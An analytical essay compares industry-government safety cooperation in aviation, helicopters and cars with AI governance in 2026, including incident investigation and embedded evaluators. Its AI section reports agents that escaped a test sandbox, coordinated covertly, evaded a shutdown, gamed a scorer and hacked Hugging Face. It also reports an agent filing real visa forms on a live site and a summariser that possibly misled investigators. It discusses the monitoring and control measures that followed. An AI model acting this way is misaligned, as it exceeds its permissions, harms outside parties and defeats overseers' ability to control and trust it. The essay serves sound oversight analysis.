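Mark's *International Helicopter Safety Team Reports Decline in Accidents Around the World* reports the team's announcement that accidents in 50 countries fell by 29 per cent between 2013 and 2016. Starting from 2013 makes the decline look larger, because Hirschberg describes an unexplained spike in accidents that year. The Vertical Flight Society's *Vertical Aviation Safety Team (VAST)* states that the 80 per cent goal "has not yet been achieved".

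The helicopter team's goal was also harder to meet than CAST's, because it covered all accidents, including minor ones, while CAST's covered only fatal ones. US airlines would have missed an 80 per cent goal for all accidents too, since their total accident rate fell much less than their fatal accident rate. US helicopters improved a great deal on fatal accidents, though less than the airlines did.

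### Why helicopter operators fell short

At a 2011 conference, FAA head Randy Babbitt said the way to reach the goal was to get operators "to take ownership of the solution". FlightGlobal described them at the time as nowhere near on track to reach it. Hirschberg later gave much the same explanation, saying that more operators were following the team's recommendations each year, but small operators and private owners largely were not.

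Hirschberg thinks the recommendations could achieve the 80 per cent cut if everyone followed them. He points out that operators with a safety management system were far less likely to have an accident. But a company that can afford such a system may also have better aircraft and more experienced pilots, so persuading a small operator to adopt one might help much less than this difference suggests.

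US helicopter accidents had levelled off by fiscal 2015–2019 at around 120 a year, about 20 of them fatal. Hirschberg concluded that voluntary methods alone were not enough and that it might be time for more regulation. He was writing soon after a helicopter crash near Los Angeles in January 2020 killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others. Members of Congress responded to the crash by calling for compulsory terrain warning systems, which would cost up to $35,000 per helicopter. Experts disagreed about whether such a system would have prevented the crash, and Hirschberg warned against such easy answers.

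The international team's European branch closed in 2016 and passed its work to a safety promotion network under the European regulator. The team itself became a foundation in 2019 and the Vertical Aviation Safety Team in 2021. The US Helicopter Safety Team, formed in 2013, continues and now sets different goals for different kinds of flying. It aims to halve fatal accidents in commuter and on-demand flights by 2029, but to cut them by only 10 per cent in private flying, crop spraying and carrying external loads. The team apparently expects much less from voluntary measures outside passenger services.

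### What carmakers borrowed from aviation

In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, was looking for a way to share safety data on driverless cars. Its chief safety scientist thought ASIAS might be a good model, according to Route Fifty's *DOT, industry discuss ways to share driverless car data* (2017). NHTSA and a group of carmakers formed the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) in 2018.

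PARTS copies ASIAS closely. Members join voluntarily and can leave at any time, and MITRE handles their data, as it does for ASIAS. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* explains that members decide by consensus and that the regulator has one vote like everyone else. The Transportation Department pays the full cost. By 2025 the partnership had 11 carmakers with nearly 80 per cent of the US market, though Tesla was not among them.

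Carmakers know which safety features each car had when it left the factory, and police reports show which cars crashed. MITRE links the two. Its second study, completed in January 2025, used data on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. The table gives the main results from PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025).

| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
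| Automatic emergency braking, all models studied | Front-to-rear | 49 per cent |
| The same, 2015–17 models | Front-to-rear | 46 per cent |
| The same, 2021–23 models | Front-to-rear | 52 per cent |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles | 9 per cent |

Older cars with automatic braking had 54 crashes for every 100 they would have had without it, and newer ones had 48, about a ninth fewer. Lane-keeping systems slightly reduced crashes in which a car left the road, by amounts that varied with the speed limit.

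CAST could never measure one of its safety enhancements this precisely. The car study was not an experiment, and people who buy cars with automatic braking may drive differently from those who do not. But a large effect is more credible because a separate insurance industry study of pickup trucks found that automatic braking cut crashes by more than 40 per cent (Taipei Times, 2022).

### What the carmakers' partnership leaves out

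PARTS copied aviation's data system but not CAST. PARTS members study safety features, and each company then decides what to do about the results, without choosing measures jointly or committing to carry them out. In a separate voluntary agreement, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic braking standard on 95 per cent of light-duty models.

The partnership also does not tell the public which carmaker's system works best. Each company privately learns how its own cars compare with the average. NHTSA sees only the combined results, so it cannot use PARTS to find a company whose brakes perform badly. This secrecy probably makes carmakers more willing to join, but it most protects the companies whose systems perform worst.

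Carmakers also help design the studies of their own products. A General Motors employee and an NHTSA official led the methods group for PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). MITRE does the analysis, which limits this conflict of interest. Rival companies would notice a method that favoured one of them, but they would have less reason to object to a method that made the whole industry look good. Driverless cars prompted the idea for PARTS, but it has so far concentrated on features that assist a human driver.

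### Which differences mattered

The last row of the table is a judgement, not a measurement.

| | Airlines | Private flying | Helicopters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | 45 airlines in ASIAS, with nearly all airline flights | Owners of most of 275,000 aircraft | Many companies and private owners | A small number of carmakers |
| Resources | Mostly large companies | Mostly individuals, some companies | Mixed | Large companies |
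| Data | Detailed flight recordings | Few recorders, estimated hours | Accident reports, some flight recordings | Millions of police reports matched to equipment |
| Regulator's reach | Can ground an airline | Can write rules, but the committee avoids them | Differs by country, and the team avoided new rules | Can set standards, but is an equal member of PARTS |
| Cost of one crash to rivals | Probably high | Probably low | High after a famous crash | Probably low |

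The evidence is strongest for operators' resources. Small helicopter operators were slower to adopt the recommended measures, and in the 1990s turboprop operators bought far fewer terrain warning systems than jet airlines, even though the FAA regulated both groups. Corporate flying is also much safer than flying amateur-built aircraft, but that comparison is weaker evidence about joint safety work because the aircraft and pilots also differ.

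The effect of having many operators is harder to isolate, because operators in such industries also tend to have less money. Getting 45 airlines to agree is easier than getting tens of thousands of aircraft owners to agree, and a trade association cannot commit a private pilot to anything. PARTS shows that a few large companies will pool data, but not that they would also agree to costly measures.

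A regulator's power to require equipment also made a clear difference in at least one case, since few owners of private turbine aircraft had ordered terrain warning systems before the FAA required them. But US helicopters became much safer through a mainly voluntary programme, so rules are not the only way to improve safety. They matter most for owners whom a voluntary team cannot persuade.

Better data helps people choose safety measures and check the results, but it does not make anyone adopt them. The helicopter team knew what it wanted operators to do but could not get enough of them to do it. In private flying, poor data did more direct harm because it gave the committee a reason to reject a goal based on the accident rate.

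How ambitious a team's goal was explains little about its results. The helicopter team adopted CAST's goal of an 80 per cent reduction and missed it. The private flying committee met its goal, but that goal required little change.

A major airline crash might frighten passengers away from every airline, which would give each company a reason to help its competitors stay safe. A private pilot's crash has very little effect on other pilots. This difference could explain why airlines cooperated so readily, but the effect of one company's crash on its rivals is mostly conjecture, and GAO, Hirschberg and the PARTS studies do not measure it. The helicopter industry's experience suggests that the effect has limits. A series of widely reported crashes brought the industry's leaders together in 2005, but many small operators still did not adopt the measures that followed.

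## Joint safety work among AI developers, governments and outside evaluators

By December 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI systems were cooperating on safety with one another, governments and outside researchers through several separate arrangements. None of these brought everyone together to choose safety measures the way CAST does. The best documented arrangement is an inquiry into an attack that took place in July 2026. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were taking a hacking test at the developer OpenAI when they escaped their closed test environment, cooperated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

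### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Eight days later, OpenAI (2026) said in an update that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to confirm what the agents had done, and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood researches AI safety. OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August.

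The outside team consisted of two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July. The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

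The agreement excluded much of what an accident investigator would want to know. The team was not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. After an airliner crash, the NTSB decides for itself what to examine, and for its report on the Washington collision it reviewed years of FAA data.

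Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It had planned for two days at its offices but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, after they pointed out gaps in their data. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

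The team could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. The team also had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, to search and summarise it. That model had also powered the other 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

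OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some context about the research model's training and use. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. The NTSB does not have this problem, because it can investigate a crash without being invited.

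### Where the two accounts differ

The reports disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the test's automatic scorer and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI's account also includes this motive, saying that most agents already had the correct answer but believed the scorer would check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do. The reports differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that already has them.

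Both reports also cite impossible tasks as a cause. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs have no solution of the intended kind. OpenAI counts 198 of 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The 30 to 40 per cent estimate and the 22 per cent count could both be right, since a model might reach the correct answer by an unintended route.

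More importantly, only OpenAI's account covers the warnings its staff received. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the response did not realise how much the agents had been cooperating. Agents were communicating again by the next day, and OpenAI did not detect this until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

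Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed this up as a failure to act on several warning signs. The June alert and the July restart both fall within the dates OpenAI gave the outside team, but the team's scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's response. Fortune (2026) reported that the team could examine only 7 to 13 July. This misstates the formal scope but is close to what happened in practice, because virtually all the transcripts were from 7 July or later.

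The public therefore has only OpenAI's explanation of why its staff missed the earlier signs, and the company says it is still reviewing the question. CAST's analysis teams asked why people had failed to act, but the outside team could ask such questions only about the agents, not the company.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the reports came out. The company now requires automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI also promised clearer rules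 on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, the two decisions that had gone badly in June and July.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging the system against an attack it already understood. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the remedies. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the same organisation.

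### Rival companies and government testers

The other arrangements differ in who writes the safety measures, who checks them and who can force a company to act.

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who checks | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members themselves | Nobody |
| Government testing agreements | Each company | Government institutes | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Outsiders whom the company selects | Nobody |
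| White House accord | Each company, under shared pledges | Outside auditors or evaluators | Nobody |
| Illinois audit law | The legislature, which requires the audit | Independent auditors, from 2028 | The state |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in their models. The Forum resembles the team that airlines and manufacturers had in 1997, before the FAA joined them to create CAST. Its members can agree on good practice, but the Forum does not penalize a company that ignores the advice.

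Government testers work with one company at a time. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The UK has a similar institute, and both have since been renamed. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. The institutes could report what they found, but the agreements gave them no power to stop a release.

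Such tests can also reveal accidents. Wijk and colleagues, citing an incident report from the UK institute, note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. OpenAI was therefore not the only developer with this problem, which is the kind of shared hazard that CAST studies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's timeline supports this argument, since agents left their first messages for one another during training in May, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits from more work of this kind, but its point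 about timing is correct.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. The table shows what the two companies had arranged by late November.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with near-employee access, and Anthropic cannot veto findings |
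| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons chapter of its August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months |
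| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of its internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with findings also published |

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company set up the scheme because it cannot publish all its safety information without helping malicious users or competitors, but evaluators can examine that information and tell the public what they conclude. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's team has Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic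 can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them in public without revealing what the company removed.

These terms are much better than those of the Hugging Face inquiry, where OpenAI could cut any non-public information. They followed hard bargaining in which, according to Reuters, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

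UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in the largest banks. The METR researchers have similar access but less authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

Accenture's independence is harder to defend. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and that the two already run a joint business group. Other evaluators argue in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

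OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes a narrower scheme. Apollo, for example, gets relevant code, training results and unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed questions, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not check.

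Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms so far do fall short, but OpenAI calls this a first phase, and its evaluators together cover training, testing and internal use of its models. Anthropic has given one organisation broad access, while OpenAI has split a smaller amount of access among four.

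### The accord and the law

On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to bring in independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Anthropic mentions the accord in its October announcement. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators before the signing, so the accord probably matters more for the other four companies.

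The Illinois law goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028, so companies will no longer be able to opt out. But a compulsory audit can still be weak if the company controls the evidence, as Boeing largely did when the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

American authorities have also begun to investigate past incidents. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI developers, and in November California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, so California may be able to examine the decisions from June and July that the METR and Redwood team could not.

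### How the arrangements compare with CAST

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to bringing competitors together. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models. Six rival companies signed the White House accord, but each chooses its own evaluators and decides what to do about the findings. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may notice problems they share, but it cannot commit either company to fixing them.

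The AI arrangements include no equivalent of the pilots' and controllers' unions on CAST. AI companies' employees take part mainly as sources of information. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, while OpenAI selects the people Apollo may interview. Ordinary staff may see trouble before their leaders understand it, as the OpenAI team did in May, but none of these arrangements gives them a say in what is done about it.

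AI developers share some incident data, but much less than companies in aviation do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. Like ASIAS, this arrangement lets rivals contribute to a shared analysis without showing one another their data. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whereas airlines send data to ASIAS continuously.

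The Decoder reports that METR found dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and has asked developers to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Without such logs it would be hard to set a common numerical goal. CAST could aim for an 80 per cent cut because everyone could count fatal accidents and departures. There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, and no obvious equivalent of a departure to divide by. California's 80 incidents and METR's dozens cannot serve as a baseline, since a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them.

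Of these features, named commitments have developed fastest. OpenAI has said which training and testing it will monitor and how quickly staff should respond to an alert. The embedded evaluators work on defined subjects, in some cases for fixed periods. But these are one company's commitments, and no joint team tracks them. METR's assessment of monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run may be the first substantial outside check on a promise the company made after the attack.

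CAST's last feature is a regulator that can turn an agreed measure into a rule, as the FAA did with jet engine inspections. No US federal agency does the same for frontier developers. If outside evaluators concluded that OpenAI's 30-minute limit works well, other companies would still be free to ignore it.

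## Arguments for and against a joint safety team for AI

The White House accord of September 2026 mostly describes what six AI companies "should" do. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies commit to meeting regularly to set standards and best practices. People disagree about whether AI developers should write safety norms together, which is the accord's firmest promise.

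### Builders and outsiders

The argument for letting AI companies write the rules is that they have the expertise. Hatheway (2026), a critic of industry influence, reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Legislators who ignore these researchers may require something useless or miss the real danger.

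Some people conclude that careful companies should build frontier AI, because otherwise less careful ones will have the knowledge and shape the norms. Anthropic has long defended its existence in roughly this way, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. This argument is about who influences the norms, which is a weaker claim than that only builders can produce workable ones.

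The US government's new Super Intelligence Force plans to let industry lead on safety, writes Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. AI founders and investors welcomed that approach, partly because they expected higher profits, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

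Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, argues in *Slippery slop* that AI companies need outside oversight. She points to Meta, which began governing itself more visibly around 2018. Jury trials later revealed that it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Khan wants authorities to apply existing laws on defective products, negligence and consumer protection to AI companies now, and she wants Congress to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

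Khan describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as proposing that companies police themselves, with an antitrust exemption so that they can agree to slow down. Amodei also called for outside evaluators inside the companies, and the companies that signed the accord had spent September demanding binding federal oversight, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. At least in public, the leading AI companies do not claim that they alone can write the rules, and some insiders do not trust their employers to do it. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law".

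*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside rules. Federal standards, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to work with the national laboratories to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The plan partly answers the argument about knowledge, because the national laboratories employ scientists and do not sell AI products. But six months is very little time to agree on how to measure a model's danger.

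### The argument from CAST, premise by premise

CAST seems to offer a way out of this dispute. The argument goes as follows:

1. The dispute assumes that either insiders or outsiders must write safety measures.
2. In CAST, insiders and government wrote them together.
3. Those measures made flying safer.
4. They worked because insiders and government chose them jointly.
5. AI is enough like aviation for the same method to work.

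If all five premises hold, nobody has to choose between builders and outsiders. The need for good norms also becomes a weak reason to build frontier AI, since a person could help write them without building it.

The first premise oversimplifies the dispute. Khan can accept that regulators should consult engineers, and Amodei accepts outside evaluators. They differ more over who can overrule a company. Brundage and colleagues treat standards, incentives to follow them and evidence that companies do so as separate requirements for safety. A developer could help write a standard but have no say in whether it has met that standard.

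The second premise is true of CAST's list of measures but leaves out much of what got safety changes made, inside and outside CAST.

| Safety change | Who supplied the knowledge | Who supplied the pressure | Who could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warnings | Equipment maker, Flight Safety Foundation, government researchers | NTSB, after the Cali crash | FAA |
| Stall training | Manufacturers, airlines, researchers | NTSB and victims' families | Congress and FAA |
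| Pilot rest | Airlines and unions | Victims' families | Congress and FAA |
| Runway safety in the 1990s | FAA and NTSB | NTSB and inspector general | Congress, through the FAA's budget |

In the first three cases, insiders knew much of what to do and somebody else insisted that they do it. The Washington collision shows what can happen when insiders raise the alarm but nobody makes the FAA respond. AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) reports that the FAA did not move the helicopter route after a very similar near miss in 2013, and that it refused a regional supervisor's request in 2023 to reduce traffic at Reagan National. After the crash, the NTSB made more than 30 recommendations to the FAA at a public hearing, with the victims' families watching.

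The third premise is probably true, though CAST may not have caused most of the fall in deaths. The fourth is less certain. Deciding jointly probably sped up changes to training and procedures that needed several organisations to act at once, but it did not settle how long pilots should rest, and it could not make the FAA fix its runways.

CAST therefore contradicts the claim that only builders can write workable safety norms, because the FAA, NASA and the unions helped write these. It does not show that outsiders could write them without builders, since manufacturers and airlines supplied much of the engineering knowledge. When the members cannot agree, somebody else has to decide, which reopens the original dispute over who should set the norms. In aviation, the FAA or Congress can make that decision.

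### Whether a seat requires building the technology

An organization can have relevant expertise and belong to a joint safety team without manufacturing the product. CAST's members include the Air Line Pilots Association, NASA and the Flight Safety Foundation, none of which builds airliners for sale. The pilots knew how crews use equipment day to day, and the foundation had studied terrain accidents before CAST did.

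The pilots are an imperfect example for outsiders in AI, however, because they operate the aircraft. Their closest equivalents in AI are the employees who train and monitor models, and the banks and hospitals that use them. NASA and the foundation are better examples, but they worked in a field where independent investigators publish detailed accident reports. An AI evaluator such as METR gets comparable information only if a developer agrees to share it. A law could give evaluators that information without requiring them to build anything.

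Building frontier AI brings some extra influence. A developer that adopts a safeguard makes it harder for its rivals to call the safeguard impossible. Large airlines did this when they bought terrain warning systems early. Manufacturers and airlines also had a draft list of priorities before the government joined them. But a careful new developer is another competitor, and it may push the others to move faster. CAST's history doesn't show whether the influence is worth that risk, because no aircraft manufacturer was founded to gain a seat on the team.

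### How AI differs from aviation

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. CAST began with decades of accident investigations and more than a thousand existing recommendations, whereas few AI safeguards have a long record. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which treats civil aviation as one model for testing AI, acknowledges that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

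A joint AI team could start with problems that computer security experts already understand, such as keeping a test environment off the internet. CAST also started with familiar problems, which delayed its work on loss of aircraft control. An AI team that did the same might wait until last to study whether a model is deliberately misleading its testers.

Commercial incentives are a second difference. An airline crash may frighten passengers away from every airline, while an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has a setback or slows down. To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitoring system would cost each of six developers $100 million a year and cut each one's yearly chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would cost the developer responsible $3 billion and each rival $1 billion, because customers would lose trust in the whole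 industry.

A developer acting alone would pay $100 million to avoid an expected loss of only $60 million. If all six adopt the system, each also benefits from the lower risk at the other five:

**0.02 × $3 billion + 5 × 0.02 × $1 billion = $160 million**

The agreement is now worth more to every member than it costs. But each member could still gain by quietly dropping the system, which would save it $100 million and add only $60 million to its expected losses. A joint team therefore has to track whether members keep their commitments.

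If an accident instead brought each rival $200 million in new business, the benefit of the agreement would fall to $40 million per developer. A team that works by consensus would then reject it, however many people outside the industry the accidents hurt. The agreement would become worthwhile for developers again if courts made the developer responsible for an accident pay more than $6 billion. Khan's proposal to enforce liability law could therefore help a joint team succeed.

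It is unclear which version is closer to the truth. Brundage and colleagues describe how contaminated baby formula in China in 2008 led to at least a decade of distrust of Chinese milk products, including those from other producers. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers several AI companies, so one developer's incident can cause trouble for others. But Homeland Security News Wire argues that the accord does not weaken the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing frontier capabilities.

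Aviation offers some reassurance that competition need not undermine AI safety. Will Hunt interviewed experts across the industry for a 2020 Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity report on how competition affected the use of AI in aviation. He found limited evidence of a race to the bottom on safety and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Gupta (2020) highlights the report's advice to use AI for tasks such as maintenance and route planning before trying flight control. But aviation companies work under strict certification rules, so their caution is weak evidence of what AI developers would do without such rules.

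Pace is another problem. Robinson told KSL that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". CAST took about three years to go from setting up its approach and landing analysis team to producing a detailed plan, and about four to study loss of awareness and choose measures. An AI team working at that speed would recommend safeguards for models that were no longer in use.

That objection is much stronger for tests of a particular model than for general precautions. Secure test environments, good logs and clear authority to stop an experiment remain useful for every generation of models. For findings that go out of date, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it if those assumptions stop being true. A joint team could similarly put expiry dates on its measures. Legislation is not reliably faster either, as the ten-year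 wait for compulsory stall training shows.

The most serious difference is that people might not get to learn from a catastrophic AI failure. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, aviation accepts that some accidents will happen and invests heavily in learning from each one. That approach is reasonable when the worst accidents kill hundreds of people, but it would be terrible for a failure that could kill millions or leave nobody able to correct the system.

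Aircraft certification requires engineers to anticipate failures that have never happened, but their predictions depend on their assumptions, and some of the assumptions behind the 737 MAX were badly wrong. Consensus is also a poor way to decide whether to train or release a model that might do irreversible harm, because a company that expects to profit could block any restriction. Hazard limits set by government suit that decision better. A joint team is better suited to failures that are survivable and frequent enough to study.

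### Near misses in place of accidents

The AI incidents of 2026 provide some of the evidence that aviation got from crashes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one and used it. The department processed none of the applications. Other developers can now check whether their own agents would also switch to a live site when a test page breaks.

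The law does not reliably require developers to report such events. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for compulsory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. Kara wants reporting laws to cover near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and to specify what data developers must keep for investigators.

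After Anthropic's disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior War Department official, in charge of designing the process, Hoefer reports. Senator Edward Markey has proposed going further, with a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* explains that the board could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings and would have no regulatory role, much like the NTSB. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The board would investigate AI-led hacks that affected federal systems or critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, so a serious failure that stayed inside a company's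 laboratory might not be covered.

Near misses are only a partial substitute for accidents as a source of safety lessons. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, monitor and report AI incidents inconsistently, which makes their records hard to combine. Investigators also learn most from a near miss about failures that resemble it. They can learn something about agents that improvise from twenty stray visa forms, but almost nothing about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Even excellent records do not guarantee action, as the FAA's unused radar data from Washington showed.

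### What AI governance authors take from aviation

Most writers on AI governance borrow from aviation's reporting and investigation systems rather than from CAST. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's confidential reporting system as an example of how to encourage people to report problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers have studied incident systems in nuclear power and aviation to design similar ones for AI. It also finds that work on domestic safety regulation is generally optimistic about adapting proven methods.

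In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, aviation professor James Higgins proposes a group like CAST in which AI companies, regulators, academics and others would look for dangers together. Every AI product would have a button for reporting unsafe or false answers to both its developer and the group. The button would bring in many more reports, but finding the important ones would be hard, as the overlooked reports from near Washington show. Higgins does not explain who would act if a company refused to carry out an agreed measure.

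Ansari argues instead that operators, regulators and investigators should belong to separate institutions, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. He also wants to separate reporting from liability, which seems to conflict with Khan's demand that enforcers hold AI executives accountable for the 2026 hacks. Aviation's reporting schemes partly resolve this conflict by protecting people who report honest mistakes, but not misconduct. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer who gives an early warning while keeping the company liable for the damage.

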